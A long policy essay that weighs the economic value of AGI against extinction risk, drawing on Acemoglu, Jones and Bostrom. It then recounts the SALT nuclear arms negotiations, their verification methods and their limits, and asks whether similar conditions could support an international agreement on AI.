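Economists try to explain where such growth would come from. In the standard model, output depends on machines and workers, and each extra machine adds less than the last because there are too few people to work with it. If about a third of income goes to the owners of machines, doubling the number of machines raises output by only about 26 percent. If AI can replace workers completely, the number of people no longer limits output, and doubling the machines doubles output. The growth rate is then sA − d, where s is the share of output that people invest, A is the yearly output from each dollar of machines, and d is the rate at which machines wear out. With s at 25 percent, d at 5 percent and A at 0.3, the economy grows by an unremarkable 2.5 percent a year. If AI becomes so cheap that a dollar of machines produces a dollar of output each year, growth rises to 20 percent.

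Replacing labour therefore leads to very fast growth only if the replacement is cheap or keeps improving. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones show in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019) that automated research could accelerate growth, but that a few essential tasks that are hard to automate could hold back the whole economy. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments in 2023 and concluded that growth could plausibly be about ten times as fast as today's if AI can replace most human labour, but that high confidence in this was unwarranted.

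Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) gives a far lower estimate. He multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each. AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks, weighted by their value, and companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of the economy. An average cost saving of about 14 percent on those tasks would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over the decade. With the extra investment that AI would attract, output would rise by about 1 percent. In an American economy of about $30 trillion, that is about $300 billion a year, less than half of what the four technology companies plan to spend in 2026.

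Acemoglu and Russell value different things. Acemoglu estimates what the AI of the early 2020s would do in ten years, leaving out scientific discoveries by AI, while Russell assumes that AGI exists and that everyone benefits. If AI could do 60 percent of all tasks at 40 percent less cost, multiplying the two figures as Acemoglu does would give a gain of 24 percent, although the method is only reliable for small changes. Anyone who uses his estimate to argue that a halt would cost little has to assume that later models won't be much more useful, in which case there would also be less reason to fear them.

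### Growth against the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk faster growth would justify. In his model, society chooses how long to use AI. During each year of use, people's consumption grows by 10 percent and there is a 1 percent chance of human extinction. Society should stop when another year's growth is no longer worth the risk.

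That point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which economists measure with θ (theta). When θ is 1, each doubling of a person's consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, but when θ is 2 or 3, each doubling adds less than the last. Jones values a year of life at about six times the average American's annual consumption. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra goods less. Society should stop when the ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the risk, which here is 10 / 1 = 10.

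If θ is 1, the ratio reaches 10 after forty years, when people are about 55 times as rich and society has run a total extinction risk of 33 percent. If θ is 2, society should stop using the AI after about four and a half years, with consumption 57 percent higher and a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the ratio is already too high at the start, and society should never use the AI.

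A similar calculation gives the largest one-off risk that society should accept in return for permanently faster growth. Suppose growth rises from 2 to 10 percent a year, and people discount each future year by 2 percent, half for impatience and half because they may die. If θ is 2, the wellbeing from consumption c is 7 − 1/c, where c is 1 today. The 7 makes a year of life worth six times a year's consumption. With discount rate r and growth rate g, total future wellbeing is 7/r − 1/(r + g), which is 325 at 2 percent growth and 341.7 at 10 percent. Society should take the risk if it is below 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent.

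| θ | Growth rises from 2% to 10% | Unlimited consumption at once | Growth rises to 10% and the death rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | Any risk below 100% | 59% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

When θ is 2, even unlimited riches would justify a risk of only about 7 percent, because nobody's wellbeing can rise above 7 in any year. Economists commonly use values of θ between 1 and 3, so people who agree about the growth and the danger may still disagree about whether to proceed.

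The last column changes the result much more than extra money does, because longer lives don't lose value in the same way as extra consumption. If AGI cures diseases, a halt would mean losing lives as well as goods, and a cautious society might accept a large risk to avoid that loss. The possible medical benefits are therefore the strongest economic argument against a long halt.

Nick Bostrom takes this argument furthest in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He counts only people alive today, and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In his simplest case, people have about 40 years left on average, but could expect about 1,400 if superintelligence kept their risk of death at that of a healthy young adult. Developing it would then raise their average life expectancy if the chance of catastrophe were below 1 − 40/1,400, or about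 97 percent.

That figure compares building superintelligence now with never building it, so it isn't by itself an argument for haste. When Bostrom assumes that safety can improve over time, a delay can be worthwhile. In many of his cases, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and pause briefly before full deployment. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. A cap or a short pause near the end of development would fit his conclusions much better than an indefinite halt now.

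The result depends on ignoring everyone who isn't born yet. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from living, and if their lives count, a few decades of delay matter little compared with even a small reduction in the risk. The forty-year figure is also based on maximising average life expectancy, but many people would refuse a gamble with a 90 percent chance of immediate death.

Jones and Bostrom both ask what would be best for a whole society. Countries outside the race face the same risk of extinction as those in it, but may receive less of the growth. If θ is 2, a country whose growth would rise only from 2 to 4 percent should accept a risk of 2.5 percent, about half as much as one whose growth would rise to 10 percent. Countries without a frontier developer therefore have reason to be more cautious, unless the leaders share the benefits.

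### Does the winner take everything?

An estimate of AGI's value to the world doesn't show what its first owner would gain. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations since the Second World War. Customers received most of the rest through lower prices. Two percent of Russell's figure would still be $270 trillion, but Nordhaus's estimate suggests that most of the benefit of AGI might reach countries that didn't build it.

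Imitation is one reason to expect this. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and the company's reported training cost was under $6 million. Dodge and Hochberg report that Nvidia's market value fell by about $589 billion in a single day as a result, in a passage they say Anthropic's Claude mostly wrote. The $6 million left out earlier research and experiments, and DeepSeek may have learned from the answers of American models. The figure therefore doesn't show that anyone could build a frontier model for that price, but it does suggest that catching up with the leading developers can cost much less than getting there first.

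Gan's model separates a follower's own research from what it learns from the leader. He assumes that the follower starts six months behind and would need twelve months to catch a leader that stopped. These assumptions imply that the follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader, a figure that is derived rather than measured. If it is roughly right, a leader that slows down also slows its followers, so it would lose less by stopping alone than the size of its lead suggests.

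Competition also pushes prices down. Stanford's 2025 AI Index found that the price of using a model about as good as OpenAI's GPT-3.5, released in 2022, fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (pieces of text) in about two years. Developers can charge high prices only for abilities that competitors don't have, and that advantage is usually brief because open-weight models catch up with closed ones within months.

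These facts count against the winner-takes-all view for today's models, but AGI might be different. A developer could keep its best system secret and use it to build a better one. Imitators would then have nothing to copy, and earlier price wars would be a poor guide to competition over AGI.

Compute may also remain scarce after the models become common. With today's shares of compute, China could run far fewer copies of an AGI than the United States, even if both had the same one. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that Western countries will keep much of their control over the chip supply for five to ten years. If compute does stay scarce, countries would benefit most from owning data centres and chip factories, and would gain less by reaching AGI a few weeks before a rival.

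A government deciding whether to stop should therefore ask what it would lose both if it got AGI a year after its rival and if nobody built it. If latecomers get most of the benefits, a government loses little by stopping alone but a lot from a worldwide halt. If the first country to build AGI can shut out everyone else, stopping alone may be ruinous.

### What this means for a bargain

AGI's high value makes a halt harder to agree on, because companies, workers, investors and future patients would all lose something. It also gives supporters of the race money to lobby against limits. But it gives negotiators more to offer than they had with surplus warheads.

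Suppose AGI would be worth 100 in total, and a race would give the leader 70 and the follower 30, with a 30 percent chance that both lose everything. The leader can then expect 49 and the follower 21. If an agreed slowdown cut the total to 90 and the risk to 5 percent, the two together could expect 85.5 instead of 70. They could divide the 85.5 so that both were better off, for instance with 57 for the leader and 28.5 for the follower.

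Some of the gain from cooperating would have to pay for inspections. In Gan's model, two countries can sustain a pause as long as the monitoring that deters cheating costs neither country more than that country gains from cooperating. Each would still be tempted to advance in secret, so an agreement would remain risky even if the gain covered the monitoring.

An agreement to share the benefits of AGI fails if either side mainly wants to dominate, because rivals can share money, medicine and computing power but can't both be ahead. A government that values its share only for being larger than its rival's won't accept a deal that increases the total but shrinks its lead. The agreement would also have to provide benefits year after year, since a party that received everything at once would have less reason to stay.

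The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 offered a similar exchange. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in return for a promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology. The nuclear powers could share reactors without handing over bombs, but peaceful and military uses could not be fully separated. Dodge and Hochberg emphasise that some of the technology and training shared under Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower proposed in 1953, ended up helping weapons programmes.

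Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal (2024) adapts that programme to AI. Hatz describes its three commitments: member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and together restrict supplies of essential inputs, such as chips, to non-members. The export controls that now divide the United States and China would become a reason to join. China would have to believe that members would get the chips, which is difficult while Washington is tightening its controls.

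What the members share matters more for AI than it did for reactors. If they give away a model's parameters, the recipient can remove the safeguards and keep using the model after leaving the agreement. If they offer access through a data centre, they can withdraw it from a country that cheats, but the recipient remains dependent on them. Sharing the results, such as medicines or cheaper energy, is the safest option but probably the least attractive to a rival that wants its own industry.

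A small group of advanced countries might also use such an arrangement to protect its position. Hatz notes that critics have made this criticism of the nuclear regime too. In the example above, the follower gains 7.5 points but remains far behind, so its government might refuse the deal. The leader could offer it more of the surplus, up to the point where the leader would rather race.

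## What SALT limited and why both sides signed

The Soviet Union trailed the United States in the nuclear race and accepted limits only after it had largely caught up. The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in 1945, but the two countries did not limit their long-range nuclear forces until 1972. An American plan to put atomic energy under international control had failed in the 1940s. The agreements of the 1960s, such as the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, did not limit how many missiles either side could build.

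### From Glassboro to Moscow

President Lyndon Johnson told Soviet leaders in late 1966 that he wanted to limit long-range nuclear arms. China's first hydrogen bomb test, on 17 June 1967, finally persuaded the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to meet him, according to American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament*. At Glassboro, New Jersey, the two sides discussed the idea only in general terms (Presidential Recordings Digital Edition, *Nixon and Arms Control*). Johnson announced on 1 July 1968 that formal talks would follow, but seven weeks later the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia, and the talks never took place. The Soviet Foreign Ministry offered to try again on 20 January 1969, the day Richard Nixon became president, according to Russian Life (2007).

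SALT opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969, with Gerard Smith leading the American delegation. Both sides kept expanding their arsenals while they negotiated. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* reports that the Soviet Union went from about 1,000 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) to about 1,500 during the talks. The United States had kept the same number of launchers (the silos and submarine tubes that hold missiles) since 1967 but was putting more warheads on its missiles.

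Nixon wanted to link an end to the Soviet missile build-up with limits on both sides' defences against missiles. On 26 May 1972 he and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which had no end date, let each side defend only two areas, its capital and one ICBM field, with up to 100 interceptor missiles at each. It also banned defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. A protocol of July 1974 reduced the two areas to one.

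The second document, the Interim Agreement, was to last five years and froze the number of offensive missile launchers.

| SALT I ceilings | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine missile launchers, 1972 level | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine missile launchers, maximum after swaps | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |
| Missile-defence interceptors, 1972 | 200 | 200 |
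| Missile-defence interceptors, from the 1974 protocol | 100 | 100 |

The Interim Agreement (1972) forbids either side to start building more fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972, but the Federation of American Scientists' text of it gives no ICBM totals. Historians have to add up the launchers that existed or were under construction, and their totals differ slightly. The Pentagon's OSD Historical Office gives 1,618 for the Soviet Union, while the Arms Control Association's *Fifty Years Ago, the First Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Began* gives 1,607.

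Either side could add submarine launchers if it dismantled the same number of old ones. The United States could trade 54 old ICBM launchers for 54 on submarines, as the Aerospace Corporation (2021) explains, but it never did. By 1978 the Soviet Union had reached its limit of 950 submarine launchers.

The agreement did not limit bombers, cruise missiles or warheads. It also left several disputes unresolved, and the two delegations recorded their positions in separate statements. The United States wanted to ban ICBMs on mobile launchers because they would be hard to count. It dropped the demand but announced that it would consider such missiles inconsistent with the agreement's aims. The Soviet Union claimed a right to more submarines if America's NATO allies built more, and the United States rejected the claim. The two sides also did not agree on what counted as a heavy missile.

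Even agreed wording could be vague. The parties promised not to increase the dimensions of their silos "significantly", which Smith and his Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, took to mean by no more than 10 to 15 percent. A silo that grows 15 percent in both width and depth holds 52 percent more (1.15 × 1.15 × 1.15 = 1.52), while one that grows 15 percent in width alone holds 32 percent more. SALT II later removed the ambiguity by limiting the increase in volume to 32 percent.

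### SALT II

The second round began in November 1972. Many American senators disliked the higher Soviet ceilings and insisted that any later treaty set equal ones. At Vladivostok in November 1974, President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed to limit each side to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which 1,320 could have multiple warheads. Settling the rest took almost five more years, mainly because the two sides disagreed about cruise missiles and about a Soviet bomber known in the West as Backfire. In March 1977 the new president, Jimmy Carter, proposed much deeper cuts, and the Soviet Union rejected them as a departure from Vladivostok.

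Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. The table compares the treaty's ceilings (American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*) with the forces both governments declared for November 1978 (Federation of American Scientists, 1979).

| SALT II category | Ceiling for each side | United States, 1978 | Soviet Union, 1978 |
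|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, then 2,250 | 2,284 | 2,504 |
| Multiple-warhead missile launchers and bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 | 1,046 | 704 |
| Multiple-warhead missile launchers | 1,200 | 1,046 | 704 |
| Multiple-warhead ICBM launchers | 820 | 550 | 576 |

To reach 2,250, the Soviet Union would have had to give up 254 launchers or bombers and the United States 34. The other ceilings were well above what either side had. The Soviet Union could have added almost 500 multiple-warhead missiles without breaking the treaty.

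The Senate never voted on SALT II. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, Carter asked senators on 3 January 1980 to delay the debate. Each government nevertheless said it would keep to the treaty as long as the other did, and both more or less did so for about six years. President Ronald Reagan continued this policy in 1982, accused the Soviet Union of violations in 1984 and 1985, and abandoned the SALT limits in May 1986.

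### How each side checked the other

SALT allowed no inspectors. Each side watched the other from outside the other's territory, using its own satellites, radars and other sensors, known as national technical means. Under both SALT I agreements, each side would use these means to check compliance, would not interfere with the other's, and would not deliberately hide anything the other needed to see. The ban on concealment did not require changes to existing construction practices, so a shipyard that already covered its submarines could keep doing so.

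The main technical reason SALT counted launchers is that satellites can photograph a silo during the months it takes to build, or a submarine in a shipyard, but cannot see how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. According to *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran, 1997), even American intelligence agencies did not know exactly how many warheads the Soviet Union's multiple-warhead missiles carried.

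SALT II avoided part of the problem by counting every missile of a given type as having multiple warheads if either side had ever tested that type with them. Each side could watch the other's test flights and pick up telemetry, the radio signals that carry data on a missile's performance. The treaty therefore banned encrypting telemetry where this would hinder checks on compliance. It also banned the Soviet SS-16 missile, partly because the SS-16 shared components with the shorter-range SS-20 and the United States feared it could not tell their deployments apart.

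The Standing Consultative Commission handled disputes. Each country sent a commissioner, an executive officer and a delegation. If American satellites spotted something suspicious, the American commissioner could ask for an explanation, and the Soviet side could give one, stop the activity or refuse. The commission could not impose sanctions (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017). A country that was still dissatisfied could only complain publicly, respond in kind or withdraw with six months' notice.

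According to the official commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' edition of the ABM Treaty, in every case the United States raised under SALT I, the Soviet Union either stopped the activity or provided information that settled the matter. It did so even though the commission handling these cases could not punish violations. But the US government later told Congress in three reports that the Soviet Union had broken its political commitment to the SALT agreements. The commission worked best while both governments still wanted the agreements to last.

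### More warheads on the same launchers

A missile with MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles) carries several warheads and can send each to a different target. The United States was already deploying them when the two sides signed SALT I, and the Soviet Union followed in 1974. Since a missile with ten warheads counted the same toward the quota as a missile with one, both sides had a reason to replace old missiles with new ones.

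In 1972 the two countries had 4,068 missile launchers between them, including those under construction, and in 1978 they had 4,058. Their warheads, including those on bombers, increased rapidly in the same period.

| Long-range nuclear warheads | United States | Soviet Union | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1972 | about 5,700 | about 2,500 | about 8,200 |
| January 1979 | 9,200 | 5,000 | 14,200 |
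| January 1981 | 9,000 | 7,000 | 16,000 |

The 1972 figures are the commonly quoted estimates. The Soviet figure fits the ceilings, since the Soviet Union had 2,358 missile launchers, no MIRVs and some bombers. The later figures come from Pentagon reports reprinted by Norris and Cochran, who consider them too low because the Pentagon's public figures leave out, for example, many of the bombs available to American bombers. Other counts are also higher, and Atomic Archive's *Easing The Tensions* says the two countries added 12,000 warheads in the decade after SALT I. By any of these counts, the number of warheads roughly doubled or more while the number of launchers hardly changed.

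Between 1972 and 1984, the number of modern Soviet ICBMs rose by 8 percent and the number of warheads on them more than quadrupled. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, used the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a Soviet official, to list the ICBM force year by year. In 1972 it had 1,293 modern ICBMs with one warhead each. In 1984 it had 1,398 ICBMs, of which 278 carried ten warheads, 360 carried six and 140 carried four. Those 778 missiles had 5,500 warheads, and the single-warhead missiles brought the total to about 6,000.

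MIRVs also made a first strike look more attractive. An attacker would want to aim two warheads at each enemy silo, in case one failed, so destroying America's 1,054 ICBMs would take about 2,100 warheads. That would have required about 2,100 single-warhead missiles, more than the Soviet Union had, but only 210 missiles carrying ten warheads each. American analysts in the late 1970s warned that 210 Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy about 90 percent of the American ICBM force.

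The warning depended on how accurate the missiles were, which satellites could not measure. American intelligence estimated that the new Soviet missiles would typically land within 220 to 280 metres of their targets. Soviet test data put the distance at 350 to 400 metres. Podvig calculates that the Soviet force barely reached in 1991 the ability that American intelligence had credited it with ten years earlier. By then the United States had answered the supposed threat with new missiles. Both sides knew the number of launchers almost exactly, but this did little to calm American fears about what the missiles could do.

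SALT I did not stop MIRVs. Arms Control Wonk (2016) argues that their dangers were easy to foresee, but that neither side was willing to bargain the weapons away. The United States would have given up a lead, and the Soviet Union would have had to trust that the lead would disappear, or catch up before agreeing. A ban would have become harder to check with every test flight, because once a missile had flown with several warheads, the other side could not be sure that it carried only one. Negotiators had their best chance before the first tests, when neither country knew exactly what it would be giving up.

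### Why both sides signed

Historians usually attribute SALT to several conditions that came together around 1970. The encyclopaedia article *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* lists three: better relations after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, spy satellites that made inspections unnecessary, and the loss of American superiority.

Rough parity explains the timing best. A freeze in 1967 would have preserved a large American lead, and the Soviet Union did not agree to one. Smith estimated that the Soviet Union had 900 ICBM launchers in 1968 and would have between 1,100 and 1,500 by 1970, according to the Nixon Foundation's *A Glimpse of Nixon's Strategic Arms Concerns* (2016). By 1972 the Soviet Union led in launchers and the United States led in warheads and bombers, so each side could tell its generals that it was ahead in something. The OSD Historical Office explains the unequal ceilings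 as balancing a Soviet advantage in numbers against an American advantage in technology.

The United States wanted talks as early as 1966, when it was still ahead, so parity does not explain why it first sought them. A leader that expects its lead to shrink has a reason to propose a freeze early, but a rival that shares that expectation has a reason to wait. The Soviet Union waited, and got a much better deal in 1972 than it could have had in 1967.

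Mutual vulnerability made limits safe. Each side could destroy the other even after being struck first, so falling slightly behind in numbers mattered little. Podvig presents evidence against a later American intelligence claim that Soviet leaders rejected this idea and planned to fight and win a nuclear war. Around 1970 the Soviet leadership argued so bitterly over strategy that participants called the dispute a "small civil war", and it decided to put its new missiles in stronger silos that could survive an attack. A country planning to strike first would have had less need of such silos. But vulnerability alone can't explain why the two sides signed when they did, because both already had large retaliatory forces before the talks began.

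Satellites were a precondition too. Without them, the United States would have had to demand inspections, which had stalled earlier disarmament talks, or take the Soviet numbers on trust. Satellites also determined which limits were possible, which is partly why the agreement covered silos rather than warheads, but they did not give anyone a reason to want limits.

The weakness of missile defences explains the ABM Treaty better than it explains the limits on offensive weapons. An attacker could overwhelm defences more cheaply than a defender could build them. Ten extra missiles with ten warheads each would use up 100 interceptors, even if every interceptor hit its target. Both sides therefore gave up something expensive that probably would not have worked. The treaty was still useful, because a country that fears its rival's defences has to build more missiles to get through them.

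Domestic politics affected the form of the agreements more than the decision to sign. Nixon, who faced an election in November 1972, gained a successful summit, but Soviet leaders had no election to win. In its *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), the office of his adviser Henry Kissinger expected critics to say that the ABM Treaty left America with a worthless defence of its ICBMs and a "useless Washington defense that no one wants". In 1974, the United States gave up the right to defend Washington. The Senate's demand for equal ceilings shaped SALT II. Politics could also stop agreements much more easily than it could produce them, as reactions to the invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan showed.

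### Did the limits change anything?

Critics say that SALT allowed each side to do what it had already planned, and the record of both sides supports them. The United States had stopped adding launchers five years before it promised not to add any. Time's *Busload of Megatons*, from about 1970, reported a plan to put MIRVs on 496 of America's 656 submarine missiles, the same number the government declared in 1979. Podvig's tables show that work on all three of the first Soviet MIRV missiles began in 1969 or 1970, and SALT did not stop the Soviet Union from starting to deploy them in 1974 and 1975. The encyclopaedia article *SALT Treaties* accordingly describes the Interim Agreement, but not the ABM Treaty, as insignificant as arms control.

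The ABM Treaty kept both countries from building nationwide missile defences for thirty years, until the United States left it in June 2002 after giving notice the previous December. It is hard to know how much either side would have built without the treaty, since such defences might have worked badly anyway.

Defenders of SALT say it made the competition more predictable and got the two governments used to negotiating. The Arms Control Association argues that the agreements slowed the arms race, reduced the danger of war and set the standard for later treaties that went further. The number of warheads rose so fast in the 1970s that the claim about slowing the race is weak for that decade. The claim about predictability is stronger, and the Soviet MIRV force is a good test of it.

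SALT II allowed 820 ICBM launchers with MIRVs and at most ten warheads on each missile, for a maximum of 8,200 warheads on these missiles. In some American projections, the Soviet Union would have as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s, but it had about 6,000 in 1984. By Podvig's figures, it had 818 launchers that counted toward the limit that year, two below the ceiling. The treaty counted every missile of a MIRV type, including those that carried a single warhead or a radio transmitter. The Soviet Union is unlikely to have stopped so close to the ceiling by chance if it was ignoring the treaty. Soviet negotiators may have accepted 820 because their planners wanted about that many, in which case the ceiling changed little. Even then, American planners who believed the Soviet Union would stay within it could have prepared for 8,200 warheads instead of 14,000.

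The commission and the exchange of data mattered in the same way. In 1979 the Soviet Union declared how many launchers and bombers it had, and promised to update the figures regularly. American officials had their own satellites, so they did not rely on these declarations to check Soviet numbers. But the declarations showed that both sides were counting the same things, which was necessary before they could count anything more difficult under later treaties.

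### After SALT

The next agreements, which the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed with Reagan and George H. W. Bush, went further than SALT. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished a whole class of land-based missiles instead of capping it. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, inspectors told the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, by measuring the neutrons that the warheads gave off.

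The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) of 1991 limited warheads, which SALT I had left out nineteen years earlier. The State Department's text of the treaty assigns each existing type of missile a fixed number of warheads, and each new type the largest number its owner has tested it with, rather than counting warheads one by one. This method grew out of SALT II's counting rule. START II followed in 1993 but never took effect. New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear forces, and it expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

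On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin of Russia met in Shenzhen for the first three-way summit on nuclear weapons. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement contained no limits and no plan for reaching any. Xi also proposed a crisis channel between the three governments. In AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, Daryl Kimball, who runs the association, said the meeting could at best begin a process leading to sustained talks.

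China is now roughly where the Soviet Union was in the mid-1960s, behind but building quickly. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. Trump said that when he asks China to stop building, it asks whether he would give up 2,000 weapons. That cut would still leave the United States with about five times as many warheads as China. He also said that a country needs only "about ten", but that large cuts would be hard for him.

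China has long insisted that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it accepts any limit, and Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control On Agenda* that it still does. The Arms Control Association noted that Xi's published statement omitted this condition. The omission may be a first sign of flexibility, or Xi may have preferred not to raise the condition in front of his guests.

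## Checking whether the conditions behind SALT hold for AI

SALT was an exception, since states have built most of their weapons without any agreed limit. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. Two rivals could often keep the same balance of power for less money by agreeing to build less, so it is puzzling that they rarely do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to a problem that an agreement on AI would also have to solve.

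### Enough transparency, but not too much

An honest state could ease fears of cheating by letting inspectors in, but Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse because inspectors learn too much. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack it. Inspections therefore have to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Often no level of inspection meets both requirements.

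Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors. Coe and Vaynman think Saddam Hussein did this to protect his own life. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, and this belief contributed to the 2003 invasion.

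Coe and Vaynman's model shows how good the checks have to be. In each period, secret work succeeds with probability λ (lambda), brings a gain of G if it does, and costs k. The other side can reward compliance with benefits worth up to S. It withdraws them if the work succeeds, since success soon becomes obvious, or if it detects the work first, which happens with probability τ (tau). Leaving out the discount for later periods, a state complies if

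(λ + (1 − λ)τ) × S ≥ λG − k.

Suppose S is 10, G is 50, k is 0.5 and each period lasts a month. If secret work has a 5 percent chance of success each month, the inspectors need at least a 16 percent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 15 percent, they need 65 percent. At 25 percent, even certain detection would not deter cheating. If inspectors could reach at most a 40 percent chance of detection before they learned too much, the two sides could make an agreement only in the 5 percent case.

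Coe and Vaynman assume that λ is small, because little can happen in a short period. From this they conclude that if inspections revealed only cheating, the two sides could always agree, even if a successful cheat would gain a decisive advantage. With perfect monitoring, the victim would know at once and be no worse off than without an agreement. So the prospect of a decisive advantage doesn't by itself rule out limits on AI, but it might if a cheat could gain that advantage before anyone had time to respond.

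Negotiators can also make inspections less revealing. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then concluded that it couldn't accept them at its own sites. The INF Treaty of 1987 became possible after both sides settled for narrower inspections. At one factory, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a departing missile was of the banned type without learning the design of the permitted ones.

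### Missiles, reactors and AI

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that the severity of the problem depends partly on how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely armed forces and the economy use it. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely, which exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used. Vaynman and Volpe rated 24 technologies on both scales, some of them in more than one period.

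| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian uses? | How widely is it used? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles, from about 1970 | Easily | Narrowly | SALT, without inspectors |
| Reactors and enrichment plants | With difficulty | Narrowly | Non-Proliferation Treaty, with inspectors |
| Satellites and spacecraft, from about 1970 | With difficulty | Widely | Three failed attempts to limit anti-satellite weapons |
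| AI | With difficulty | Widely | Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to fail |

Missiles had not always been easy to recognise. When the superpowers discussed a freeze in 1964, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space flight. The United States demanded inspections, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and took off from well-known launch centres. Coe and Vaynman credit SALT I to better satellites, but Vaynman and Volpe point out that American intelligence had already identified the main Soviet space facilities by 1962, and argue that the photographs had become easier to interpret. Both changes probably helped. If they are right, governments could also make AI easier to check by visibly separating permitted and banned activities, for example on separate hardware,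 as Vaynman and Volpe suggest in the collection by Kreps and colleagues.

Anti-satellite weapons are a closer match for AI than missiles are. In talks that began in 1978, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also wreck one. The United States refused, but couldn't find a way to prove the Shuttle was harmless. It later concluded that inspections thorough enough to check a ban would expose its secrets in space.

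Vaynman and Volpe recommend rules on what states do with AI rather than on what they possess, although under such rules a state could respond to a violation only after the damage was done. They are pessimistic about limits on military AI, but to check a cap on all large training runs, inspectors would only have to distinguish training from other heavy computing.

### Parity, counting, speed and money

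The United States and China are closer to parity in their AI models than in the compute used to build them. Chinese models lag American ones by six to nine months, which is short compared with the four years the Soviet Union needed to match the first American atomic bomb. But the United States has five to seven times as much compute as China, and some Americans want to widen the gap. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the Hoover Institution historian Ferguson (2026) cites a paper in which Anthropic advocates a lead of 12 to 24 months and expects stricter controls to give America about eleven times China's compute.

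In 1972 each superpower could claim to be ahead in something. China can too, because it leads in generating electricity and building data centres quickly, and has a near monopoly on gallium and germanium. Rough parity holds for models but not for compute. As long as China expects to catch up, it has the same reason to wait that the Soviet Union had in 1967.

Models are much harder to count than missile silos because anyone who holds a model's file can copy it, but chips and data centres are physical objects. Hatz cites a 2023 study by Baker, who thinks that checking chips could become no harder than past checks under nuclear treaties if governments prepare the methods early. She also cites Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on chips but warn that chips emit no radiation and that a leaked model escapes any limit on hardware. Smugglers have already exploited weak controls. Dodge and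 Hochberg mention that in 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. The condition holds partly for compute, but not for finished models.

AI is changing far too fast for an agreement like SALT I, which took two and a half years to negotiate and was meant to last five. The leading AI model typically stays in the lead for about seven weeks, so the lead could change more than a dozen times during two and a half years of talks. Fast progress also raises λ, the chance that secret work succeeds before anyone responds, so inspections have to be better. SALT limited launchers, but the number of warheads on them grew. A cap on compute would have the same weakness if developers learned to build stronger models with the same number of chips.

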